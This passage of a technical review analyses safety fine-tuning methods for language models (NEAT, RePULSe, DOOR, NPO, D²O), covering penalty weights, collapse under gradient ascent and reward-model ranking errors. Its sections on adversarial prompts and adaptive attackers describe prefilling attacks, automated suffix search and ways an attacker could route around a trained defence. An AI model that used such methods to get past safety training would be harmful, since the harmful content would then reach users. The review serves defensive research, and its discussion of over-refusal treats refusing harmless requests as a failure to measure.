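With a drift penalty, a model cannot reach the lowest possible rate of bad outputs without giving up some average return, which is the reward minus the drift penalty. The researchers therefore compared the trade-offs each method could achieve between the two. RePULSe achieved better trade-offs than the other methods with the larger model, and with the smaller model when the rate of bad outputs was already low.

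The subtraction alone does not seem to explain the improvement. The researchers also tested a version that takes its bad responses from the main model instead of the trained second model. They show that subtracting the loss on these responses is equivalent, on average, to lowering the reward for bad outputs, which ordinary reinforcement learning could already do. RePULSe also did better than this version, so much of its benefit probably comes from finding bad responses that the main model rarely produces. By analogy, NEAT's negative prompts might matter more than its penalty.

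The best values of β were usually 0.1 to 0.2, out of a tested range of 0.003 to 1. Higher values reduced the average return too much, and lower values did little to reduce bad outputs. Developers cannot reuse these values in NEAT, because the effect of β depends on the size of the other loss terms, and here the main term depends on the scale of the rewards.

RePULSe uses about half its computation on the second model. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples to keep the comparison fair, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model as the other methods. It still did better, but this may be because the models had nearly finished improving. With a weaker drift penalty, the models were further from that point, and the ordinary methods did far better than RePULSe with twice as many updates.

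As in NEAT, the researchers used the same reward model to guide training and to count bad outputs. They chose the score thresholds by reading examples, and most outputs below them were extremely bad. This guards against counting merely dull responses as harmful, but the count still misses any harmful responses that the reward model scored well.

### Prompts from an automated search

The researchers tested RePULSe against adversarial prompts using 10 harmful requests held out of training. For each request, they ran an automated search for extra text that would make the model start to comply. They then sampled 1,000 responses to the altered request and counted the attack as successful if any response fell below the reward threshold.

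RePULSe appeared to lower the attack success rate in both models, though in the larger one only at higher penalty weights. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues say only that this suggests some benefit. The test used 10 requests, so each success or failure changes a model's score by 10 percentage points. Averaging over several training runs reduces the noise from training, but not the uncertainty from using so few requests, because the same 10 are used each time.

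The success criterion also makes the test sensitive to a particular kind of improvement. If each response has a probability *h* of being bad, the chance of at least one bad response in 1,000 is

$$1 - (1 - h)^{1000}$$

Lowering *h* from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand therefore cuts the attack success rate from 63% to about 10%, but lowering it from 20% to 2% leaves the success rate at nearly 100%, even though a user who asks once would be a tenth as likely to get a bad response. This criterion measures reductions in rare failures well, which is what RePULSe is designed to achieve. For attacks that work most of the time, the result could be the same whether RePULSe has a large effect or a negligible one.

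### Suppression combined with refusal training

An attack can also get the model to start a harmful answer. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker supplies the first words of the answer and the model continues. Many models refuse harmful requests in their opening words but have had little training in stopping once a harmful answer has begun. NEAT's penalty makes the later words of a bad answer less likely, but it doesn't teach the model what to write instead.

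Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, add the missing half. Their method, DOOR, takes the first few tokens of a known harmful answer, places them after the request and trains the model to refuse from there. A second term suppresses the whole harmful answer. For a refusal *y_s* and a harmful answer *y_h* whose first tokens are *y_h,<k*, the loss is

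$$-\log p(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) - \frac{2}{\tau}\log\sigma\left(-\tau\log\frac{p(y_h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)$$

The first part is an SFT term on the refusal, and the second is NPO, the unlearning loss that trains only on bad examples. Unlike NEAT's penalty, NPO weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues chose NPO to avoid the instability of plain gradient ascent, which badly damaged their models in a limited set of experiments. They also include ordinary SFT on harmless instructions to preserve general ability.

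Part of their argument favours NEAT over DPO. As training proceeds, DPO's weight shrinks on the refusal as well as on the harmful answer. With τ at 1, the weight on both falls to about 1% when the refusal is ten times as likely as under the reference model and the harmful answer a tenth as likely. In DOOR, the refusal has its own SFT term, whose weight stays at 1 however unlikely the harmful answer becomes. The same is true of NEAT, provided that the best-scored response to a harmful request is a refusal or another safe answer.

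The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B this way. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on a small set of harmful examples, then used the copy to generate more harmful answers for training. They tested the trained models with prefilling attacks, prompts found by automated search, and conversations that escalate over several turns. They report that attacks succeeded much less often, especially prefilling attacks and those that add text to the end of a request.

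DOOR's strong result under prefilling is weak evidence that suppression helps, because the refusal half of the loss trains the model on almost exactly that situation. The study includes a baseline trained with SFT on the same partly harmful inputs, without NPO. DOOR's margin over that baseline is the closest measure of what suppression adds, because its margin over the original model includes the effect of both halves of the loss.

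W-DOOR, a variant of DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "However". This makes the refusal training more precise and leaves the penalty on harmful answers in place. If W-DOOR does better than DOOR, the additional gain comes from better refusal training rather than from a stronger penalty.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker, who designs attacks around how a model was trained, is a much harder test than a fixed collection of adversarial prompts. Zhao, Cai and colleagues used established attack methods that are all older than DOOR, so none were designed around its training. An attacker who knew that DOOR teaches a model to refuse after the first few tokens of a harmful answer could, for example, try supplying a much longer opening.

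Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues appear to have run a new search against each trained model, which is closer to an adaptive attack. But each search looked for a prompt that would produce a target chosen in advance, the first few words of a compliant answer, adapted from the output of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Training that makes those words unlikely could defeat the search even if the model could still begin a harmful answer in other ways. An attacker who knew about the penalty could target those other openings, or ask for the same content in a form that the penalised examples did not cover.

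Neither experiment therefore shows how well a penalised model would resist an attacker who had studied its defences. An attacker who can fine-tune the model could also try to weaken its safety that way, since Zhang and colleagues' models became much less safe after further training on harmless data alone.

### Instructions to act harmfully

In the three penalty studies, the harm is mainly in the user's request. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about NEAT's case, where an instruction to act harmfully is followed by a question that may be innocent. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests would not necessarily learn to ignore such an instruction and answer the question properly.

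DOOR suggests one way to train for this. Its refusal term keeps the harmful text in the model's input, so the model practises recovering from the same kind of context that an attacker would create. NEAT's equations leave the negative prompt *n* out of both the SFT term and the penalty. A developer could instead train the model to give the good answer after the negative prompt by lowering

$$-\log p(y_{\text{best}} \mid n, x)$$

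In the screwdriver example, the model would learn to explain the tool correctly even when told to mislead the user. RePULSe could similarly penalise bad answers given under such instructions, since it works with any set of training prompts. If some of those prompts included instructions to act harmfully, the second model would search for bad answers that the main model might still give in response, and training would penalise the main model for them.

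Either change would require training on many different instructions, so that the model does not learn to recognise only one wording. It would also require examples in which an unpleasant role is legitimate, such as writing a villain's lines for a play. Otherwise the model might learn to ignore all requests to take on a character, which would be another form of over-refusal.

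## Does the penalty damage fluency and helpfulness, and what prevents it?

Gradient ascent on its own can reduce a language model to gibberish within a few dozen steps. NEAT combines it with an SFT term and did not produce gibberish, but its published measurements could miss other damage. The main remedies either weaken the penalty on a bad response as it becomes unlikely or pull the model back towards good text.

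### Three kinds of damage

A penalty can make a model less fluent, so that it repeats words or produces broken sentences. It can also reduce the model's knowledge or skill, so that it writes smoothly but gets facts or arithmetic wrong. And it can make the model refuse harmless requests. Any of these problems can occur without the others, so each needs its own measure.

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, but they also need to read samples because repetitive text can be highly predictable and so have low perplexity. Many studies test knowledge with MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions with four options each, on which guessing would score 25%. To measure over-refusal, researchers count refusals of harmless prompts such as those in XSTest.

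Perplexity on reference answers is a poor substitute for the other two measures. It is based on the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference answer, given the tokens before it. Suppose a helpful reference answer has 50 tokens and an average loss of 1.0, which gives a perplexity of 2.72. If the model now opens nearly all its answers with a refusal, the probability of the reference answer's first token might fall to a hundredth of its old value. That adds 4.6 to the loss on that token but raises the perplexity only to 2.98. The tendency to refuse may not affect the later tokens, because the model predicts them with the helpful answer already under way.

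This increase of about 10% is close to the gap between NEAT's perplexity and SFT's. NEAT's printed answers show no sign of widespread refusals, but its perplexity could not have ruled them out.

Lost knowledge can be just as hard to detect from perplexity. If only one of the 50 tokens carries a date, and its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.08, the perplexity rises only from 2.72 to 2.85, even though the model would now usually get the date wrong.

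### Collapse under gradient ascent

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured how gradient ascent affects a model on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark about 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

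The researchers used two measures. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one trained without data on the deleted authors. The test looks for differences in the probability each model gives to correct answers relative to incorrect ones, and the researchers counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. "Model utility" combines nine scores for the probability and accuracy of answers about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

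Under plain gradient ascent, utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, because a model that produces gibberish does not resemble one that was never trained on text about an author. Forgetting 5% of the authors used only 200 training pairs in batches of 32, so ten passes took about 60 steps.

A utility of zero makes the failure sound more complete than it is, because utility is a harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. Eight scores of 0.7 and one of 0.01 would have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. The models' answers are stronger evidence of collapse, since models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or write nonsense.

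Zhang, Lin and colleagues also added cross-entropy on the text the model should retain, with the same weight as the gradient ascent. This resembles NEAT's SFT term and penalty with β set to 1. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, with or without the extra term. When the task was to forget 5% or 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05. Even when trained on the retained text, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors with gibberish.

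The researchers attribute the collapse to the constant size of the steps. As in the logit calculation for NEAT, the push never gets weaker, and it changes parameters that the model also uses for other text.

The researchers followed this more closely on a small classification problem with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain, tuning the learning rate for each method. Most methods came very close to the desired behaviour on the 200 examples within 1,200 of the 2,000 steps. Gradient ascent continued past that point, and its errors on the retained examples kept growing, even when the loss included those examples. Stopping early would avoid much of the damage, but the researchers found no pattern on TOFU that a developer could use to decide when to stop.

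NEAT trained for far longer without a visible collapse, so these results do not apply to it directly. A β well below 1 may explain the difference. The data also differ. The TOFU runs repeatedly penalised the same few hundred answers, whereas NEAT spread its penalty over a much larger set of queries and could replace the worst response when a new sample scored lower.

### Making the push fade

NPO, the method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose, keeps the direction of gradient ascent but multiplies each gradient by

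$$W = \frac{2r^{\tau}}{1+r^{\tau}}, \qquad r = \frac{p(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. At the start of training, *r* and the weight are both 1. With τ at 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. As τ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and NPO approaches plain gradient ascent.

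NLCL, the bounded penalty that Lu and colleagues tested on harmful requests, has a different weight. Differentiating its loss, −log(1 − *Q*), shows that it multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

where *Q* is the probability of the bad response. The definition of *Q* matters a great deal for long responses. If 100 tokens have an average probability of 0.5 each, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the weight is zero for all practical purposes. If *Q* is instead the geometric mean of the token probabilities, it is 0.5 and the weight is 1. The large drop in harmful answers that Lu and colleagues measured suggests that they either normalised for length or applied the loss to each token separately, since otherwise the penalty would have had almost no effect on answers of ordinary length.

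The table compares the effect of these weights on a single penalised token that starts with a probability of 0.5. It gives the downward push on the token's logit, with a penalty weight of 1 for all three methods and τ set to 1 for NPO.

| Current probability | NEAT's penalty | NPO | NLCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

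NEAT, NPO and NLCL all start with the same push. By the time the token's probability drops to 1%, NEAT's push has almost doubled, while NPO's has fallen by more than 90% and NLCL's by 98%.

NPO computes *r* for the whole response, so its push fades sooner on longer responses. If each token of a 100-token response falls to 90% of its starting probability, the probability of the whole response falls to about 0.003% of its starting value. With τ at 1, the weight would then be 0.00005, and training would practically stop even though each token's probability had changed little. With τ at 0.1, the weight would still be 0.52. A developer who wants to suppress long harmful answers therefore needs a small τ or an average over tokens.

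Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly double it under NPO.

The TOFU experiments support this. NPO reached a stable plateau. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with retained text forgot them meaningfully while keeping most of the model's utility. The model's answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, and it still answered other questions correctly.

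TOFU's goal differs from that of safety training, because a developer has no reason to want harmful questions answered fluently but wrongly. The researchers say that gibberish might be tolerable if the only aim is to stop undesirable content. Fluency on other questions is the more relevant result for NEAT.

*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* uses two kinds of constraint to address the same problem. The method samples several solutions to each reasoning question, some right and some wrong, and trains the model with a loss that ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. Lowering the scores of the wrong solutions without any constraint degraded the models. The paper's explanation is that even the wrong solutions come from a capable model and are of respectable quality.

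The simpler remedy blocks the gradient through the wrong solutions, so training raises the right ones and never directly lowers the others. The other remedy allows a limited push. For one right and one wrong solution, let *g* be the right solution's lead in average log-likelihood per token and *m* the lead that the developer wants. Apart from a common positive factor, the wrong solution's gradient has the coefficient

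$$e^{\,g-2m} - e^{-g}$$

A negative coefficient makes the wrong solution less likely, and a positive one makes it more likely. If *m* is 0.3, the coefficient is −0.30 at a lead of 0.1, zero at a lead of 0.3, and +0.30 at a lead of 0.5. Training therefore makes the wrong solution less likely until the lead reaches *m*, and more likely again if the lead exceeds *m*.

Lifting would be hard to justify for NEAT, whose worst response may be dangerous advice. A cap gives the protection without it. The developer could replace the penalty in the total loss with

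$$-\beta \min(L_{\text{pen}},\, C)$$

whose gradient is zero once the loss on the worst response exceeds *C*. In the screwdriver example, the advice to grip the metal tip had a loss of 50. With *C* at 60, training would push it to 60 and then leave it alone, and with β at 0.1 this term could never lower the total by more than 6. A single cap would treat long answers differently, since a 300-token answer may have a loss above 60 before training begins. A cap on the average loss per token would avoid that.

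### Training on the model's own answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, use a fading weight together with good text from the model itself.

The D²O method relies on human labels only for the bad responses. The stated reason is that the "good" responses in existing datasets are too unreliable to imitate. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, both responses are unsafe in 47% of the pairs.

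In place of human-approved answers, D²O uses anchors, which are responses that the model itself generates. For each of 14,016 prompts, Duan and colleagues sampled 11 responses, each after a different instruction to avoid harmful content, and then removed the instructions before training. With the settings they used, the loss for a bad response *y_bad* and anchors *y₁* to *y_K* is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{p(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}\right)$$

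This is DPO with the single chosen response replaced by an average over the anchors. One harmful anchor does limited damage because it is averaged with ten others. The weight on the gradient starts at 0.5 and, with τ at 0.1, falls to 0.007 once the bad response's log-likelihood has dropped by 50 more than the anchors' average.

The table gives results for Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter starting model. Two reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat Alpaca's. "Safe SFT" is fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses, and "Self-Align SFT" is fine-tuned on the anchors.

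| Method | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13% | 38.63 |
| Safe SFT | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.08% | 33.20 |
| Self-Align SFT | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71% | 27.03 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43% | 38.61 |
| DPO on the anchors | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% | 38.64 |
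| D²O without anchors | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32% | – |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% | 38.66 |

The gradient-ascent model seems to have hardly changed, although Duan and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic unlearning. Its harmfulness, helpfulness and MMLU scores are all close to Alpaca's. Its low win rate doesn't show damage, because GPT-4 often called a tie. Another model in the study won only 21.81% of its comparisons, yet GPT-4 rated 80.22% of its answers as at least as good as Alpaca's. The gradient-ascent baseline also trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions, to counteract the damage. This training may have cancelled much of the effect of gradient ascent, or that effect may have been too weak from the start.

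The two methods that use no bad responses had the biggest losses on MMLU. The learning rate could explain this, since it was 100 times higher for SFT than for DPO and D²O. Either way, if MMLU fell during NEAT training, a developer could not assume that the penalty was the cause.

Without its anchors, D²O has the same loss as NPO, apart from a constant factor. That version made Alpaca less harmful but lowered its helpfulness score by 1.63. Adding the anchors reduced harmfulness much further but recovered only 0.32 of the lost helpfulness. DPO on the same anchors kept helpfulness at Alpaca's level but reduced harmfulness less than D²O did.

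The anchors have to be good. When Duan and colleagues sampled them without the instructions to avoid harm, harmfulness fell only to 1.09. In a separate test on Phi-3-mini, which had already gone through preference training, they used GPT-4o to select better anchors, and helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78 while harmfulness barely changed. This fits NEAT's large gain from positive prompts, and it suggests that improving the good responses restores helpfulness more directly than weakening the penalty.

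Either over-refusal or appropriate refusals could account for part of the drop in helpfulness. The test prompts come from a safety dataset, and refusing a dangerous request may well score low for helpfulness. The study has no set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so its results cannot distinguish between the two.

### Penalising drift from the starting model

Good examples protect a model only on text like those examples. A developer can add broader protection by penalising the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the starting model. One version, at a single position, is

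$$\sum_k p_{\text{ref},k}\log\frac{p_{\text{ref},k}}{p_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to the logit of token *k* is *p_k* − *p_ref,k*. The pull is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, so it can balance a push that never fades.

Suppose the starting model refuses the harmless question "How to kill a Python process?" with probability 0.05. Training against harmful answers to other queries might steadily push up the refusal's logit here too, with a strength of 0.1. If the KL term has a weight of 1 and includes this prompt, its opposing pull reaches 0.1 when the refusal's probability is 0.15, and the drift stops there. Without the KL term, nothing in the penalty itself would stop the drift.

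The choice of prompts matters as much as the weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues added a KL term on retained text to gradient ascent, but the model still failed their test for forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. Divergence on the text to be forgotten grew explosively under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level in the more successful models. They therefore advise against deliberately maximising this divergence, which an earlier method did.

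Evidence from other methods is more encouraging about fluency. Penalties for drifting from the starting model lowered RRHF's perplexity and gave RePULSe's small model more natural phrases. NEAT has no such penalty, but adding one would need little extra memory, because switching off LoRA's added matrices recovers the starting model.

A KL term on harmless prompts that look dangerous could address over-refusal directly. A fading penalty alone probably would not, since NLCL's penalty fades and NLCL still caused over-refusal. Weakening the penalty on bad text does not teach the model which prompts it should not refuse.

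### Penalising only some tokens

Most words in a bad answer are harmless. In "Hold the screwdriver by the metal tip", the danger lies in the last two words, but NEAT's penalty also lowers the probability of "Hold", "the" and "by". A selective penalty gives each token a weight *m_t* between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{sel}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_{\text{worst},t} \mid x, y_{\text{worst},<t})$$

A token with a weight of zero contributes no gradient. If a 20-token answer has two dangerous tokens and the others have zero weight, the penalty acts directly at two positions instead of 20. The rest of the answer can still change, because all positions share the same parameters, but the penalty puts much less pressure on ordinary vocabulary and grammar.

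The developer needs a way to choose the weights. For responses that came from a negative prompt *n*, one possibility is to compare each token's log-likelihood with and without that prompt:

$$\log p(y_t \mid n, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The difference would be large where the negative prompt changed what the model wrote, and near zero for words it would have written anyway. In the example, "metal" might have a probability of 0.4 after the negative prompt and 0.01 after the plain query, while "the" might have 0.9 in both cases. The penalty would then apply to "metal" but not "the". But once the model has written "metal", the word "tip" may be likely with or without the prompt, so this rule could miss it.

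Results on TOFU indirectly support penalising only selected tokens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their best models did well because the retained text preserved the structure of answers while NPO removed specific facts. A selective penalty would make that division explicit. It is less promising for harmful instructions made up of individually harmless words, because the harm lies in the sequence of steps, and leaving most tokens unpenalised would leave most of the instructions likely.

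### How much weight is too much?

The simplest precaution is a small β, but its size matters only relative to the other terms. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that AdamW, a standard optimiser, is insensitive to the scale of the loss because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying every term by 0.1 would change almost nothing. If the SFT gradient shrinks late in training while the penalty's does not, AdamW can enlarge the penalty's effect on each update, and a β that was safe at the start may become unsafe.

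They also varied the weight on retained text while using NPO to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. As the weight rose from 0 to 5, utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2 and then declined. Forgetting more authors required a higher weight, 5 for half of them and 12 for 90%.

Too much weight on bad responses was already a problem for RRHF's ranking loss. In *FlowCPO*, a more recent and more detailed comparison, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs of preferred and rejected images. One of their set-ups subtracts the training error on the rejected images, as NEAT subtracts a loss on the worst response.

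The training pairs were chosen with GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the objects described in the prompt. The other columns measure the accuracy of text in images, visual appeal and general human preference. All the rows use the same guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows the prompt.

| Weight on the subtracted error | GenEval | Written text | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
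|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 5.41 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 5.37 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 4.70 | −0.28 |
| 10 | Training diverged | | | |

A weight of 0.1 had a mild effect and improved GenEval, the target score. At a weight of 1, GenEval was only slightly lower than without the subtraction, but ImageReward fell far below the original model's 0.71, so someone who checked only GenEval would have missed most of the damage. With less guidance, GenEval also fell sharply, from 0.59 to 0.25.

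The arithmetic of squared errors helps to explain the pattern. Suppose the model makes one prediction *v* for both images, with targets *u_w* for the preferred one and *u_l* for the rejected one. The loss is

$$(v-u_w)^2 - \beta\,(v-u_l)^2$$

For β below 1, it has a minimum at

$$v = u_w + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}(u_w-u_l)$$

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best prediction overshoots the preferred target by 11% of the distance between the two targets. At 1, the loss has no minimum unless the targets coincide, and at 10 it falls ever faster as the prediction moves away from them. Real training doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because the two images usually give the model different inputs.

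Han and colleagues also tested a loss that avoids subtraction. It builds a mirror image of the model's prediction, so that fitting this mirror image to rejected images moves the model away from them. The loss adds both errors, so it cannot fall below zero. With a weight of 1 and their preferred settings, GenEval reached 0.84 and ImageReward stayed at 1.01. But a weight of 10 made this version diverge too, so a lower limit on the loss is not enough to keep training stable.

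The thresholds in the table do not apply to NEAT. The gradient of a squared error grows as the prediction moves further, while the cross-entropy penalty's gradient on any one logit never exceeds β in size, so language models should be less prone to sudden divergence in this respect. However, NEAT's loss has no minimum even when β is small.

RePULSe's best penalty weights do not transfer to NEAT, so a developer would have to find a safe β by trying several values. At each value, they would need to check samples, MMLU and refusals of harmless prompts, because any of these could get worse while the reward score kept rising.

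## Is the lowest-scored response the right one to penalise?

NEAT chooses the response to penalise by reward score alone:

$$y_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_{y_i} r(x, y_i)$$

This rule picks a response from every pool, however good the pool is.

### A worst response always exists

Qiao and colleagues print two answers about vampire films, which scored −5.09 and −6.72. If these were the only candidates, NEAT would train the model towards the higher-scored answer and penalise the other. The reward model may well have ranked them correctly, since the lower-scored answer names "The Omen" and "The Night Eats The World", neither of which is about vampires. But nothing in that answer is dangerous, and the penalty term has the same weight for it as for instructions to commit a crime.

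One such update does little harm, but over thousands of queries the penalty trains the model to avoid whatever low-scored responses have in common. If the reward model tends to give short answers low scores, the language model learns to avoid short answers.

The penalty also continues at full strength after training succeeds. If the model learns to ignore the negative prompt and all its new samples are good, the lowest-scored response will be one of those samples or a merely dull response from the dataset, and it will still be penalised.

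### What the penalty teaches when the choice is wrong

A reward score combines harm and unhelpfulness in one number. NEAT's negative prompt also combines them, since it is written to elicit misleading, unhelpful or harmful answers. This may be acceptable for ordinary queries. Penalising "What are you talking about?" as an answer to a question about shoes could make the model more helpful, although it does not make it safer.

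For dangerous requests, the less harmful response can also be the less helpful one. Suppose the pool contains a curt refusal that scores −6 and detailed harmful instructions that score −5. The penalty makes the refusal less likely and the SFT term makes the instructions more likely, so both terms make the model less safe. The same happens if the reward model overrates the instructions for any other reason, such as a professional tone.

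The lowest-scored response can also be nonsense. A model that samples at temperature 1 occasionally drifts into unrelated words, and a reward model will probably score the result very low. Penalising that text teaches the model little about harm. If the text was already improbable, much of the update may shift probability among other responses because of the squeezing effect. Any harmful response in the same pool also goes unpenalised, because NEAT penalises only one response per query.

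### How often do reward models get the order wrong?

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues tested a recent 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on RewardBench, before and after further training on examples it had scored wrongly. The table shows how often the model gave the better response the higher score.

| Safety test | Original | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 99.0% | 100% |
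| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 100% |
| DoNotAnswer | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 95.5% | 100% |
| XSTest, should respond | 95.2% | 93.4% |

The original model's safety average was 93.2%, but it got about one in five DoNotAnswer pairs wrong. Liang and colleagues describe these pairs as complex adversarial instructions. If a pool contained only a pair that the model got wrong, NEAT would penalise the better response and imitate the worse one. Errors on the last row, where a reward model scores a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless question, would make the penalty encourage over-refusal.

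The reward model that NEAT used ranked 88.8% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly. If about 27% of NEAT's 112,000 training queries came from red teaming, and the model's error rate was the same on those, it would misorder the dataset's own responses to roughly 3,400 red-teaming queries. The true number could be much higher, because RewardBench's pairs are probably clearer than those in HH-RLHF.

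Pairs from HH-RLHF itself are harder to rank. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained one reward model on 42,537 HH-RLHF pairs and another on 75,077 pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. On 512 test pairs from each dataset, the models matched the human ranking 63.28% and 68.75% of the time, respectively. Some of the mismatches come from noisy human labels rather than reward model errors, but a developer who relies on these scores cannot tell which.

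Pathmanathan and Huang also searched for responses that their reward models scored wrongly, and found both good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. To find the good responses, they started with a model trained to behave well and, at each step, chose one of its most likely next tokens that lowered the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find the bad responses, they trained a model on reversed preferences and chose tokens that raised the reward.

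Simpler methods that did not use the reward model to guide the search, including random changes to the text, also found bad responses with high scores, but did poorly at finding good responses with low scores. If the same pattern holds for NEAT's reward model, harmful responses may go unpenalised more often than good responses are penalised.

Both kinds of error may matter more as training goes on, because the language model changes while NEAT's reward model stays the same. Pathmanathan and Huang also found that their reward models did worse on responses with extra words, repeated harmful phrases, or harmful words in capitals or with spelling mistakes. If such changes keep the reward model from detecting harm, NEAT could penalise a plainly worded harmful answer but not a misspelt version of it.

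These errors seem to affect models trained with the scores. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, safer on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With the original reward model and 3,000 adversarial prompts, 86% of its answers were completely safe. When they improved the reward model first, 91% were completely safe with only 2,000 samples, and 95% with 4,000. The model refused harmless prompts about equally often with the original reward model (9%) and with the improved one and 4,000 samples (10%). NEAT uses the scores differently but depends on them just as heavily.

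### Good responses that look bad by chance

A reward model is least reliable on kinds of response that rarely appear in its training data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyses what happens when a good response appears in so few comparisons that it looks bad by chance. If the good response has a true reward one point higher than its rival's, the usual formula for converting rewards into win probabilities still gives it a 27% chance of losing a single comparison. Its chance of losing most of ten comparisons is only about 3%, so more data would usually correct the mistake.

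Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several preference methods can damage a good model in this way. Their example has three possible responses and a starting model that already behaves as well as any model of its type can. After training, there is at least a 10% chance that its expected true reward has fallen by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result covers DPO with and without an SFT term. The SFT term doesn't prevent the damage because it trains the model towards the response marked as preferred, and here the good response is marked as rejected.

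The proof covers a deliberately simple case, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is in language models. NEAT also uses reward scores rather than individual human labels. But a reward model trained on too few examples of some kind of answer will make the same mistake each time it scores that answer, so scoring it again does not help, whereas asking more people would.

Choosing the minimum makes this problem worse, because it tends to select responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. Suppose four answers are equally good. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on three answers in a familiar style and 2 points on the fourth, which is unusual. The unusual answer gets the lowest score about 42% of the time, compared with about 19% for each of the others. It also gets the highest score about 42% of the time, so NEAT would often train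 strongly towards or away from an answer that is no better or worse than the others.

### Harm among the best-scored responses

Selection errors also affect the SFT term. Duan and colleagues found only a small difference in harmlessness between the preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF. They also ran a toxicity classifier on preferred responses from existing datasets and found "non-negligible toxicity". They warn that training on such responses can reinforce harmful content.

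Such responses are likely in the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, where a preferred reply only had to seem less harmful than its rival.

If every response in a NEAT pool is harmful, the SFT term trains the model to give the least harmful one. With β at 0.1, this term has ten times the weight of the penalty. The ranking loss can also make a harmful response more likely. If two harmful responses score −7 and −9, and the model is more likely to give the second, the ranking loss makes the first more likely, although a safe model should give neither. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of losses that rank a whole list of responses.

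A positive prompt reduces this risk by adding a response that is probably safe, but only if the reward model scores that response highest.

### Other ways to choose

Four invented responses to "How do I unblock a sink?" show how much the selection rule matters.

| Response | Reward score | Safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger, then clean the pipe under the sink | −2.0 | Safe |
| Mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas | −3.5 | Unsafe |
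| Call a plumber | −4.0 | Safe |
| A string of unrelated words | −9.0 | Safe |

The next table shows which response each rule would penalise, first from the full pool and then with the nonsense removed.

| Rule | Full pool | Without the nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | Unrelated words | Call a plumber |
| Any score below −5 | Unrelated words | None |
| Any response labelled unsafe | Mix two products | Mix two products |
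| Response that scores close to the best | Usually mix two products | Usually mix two products |

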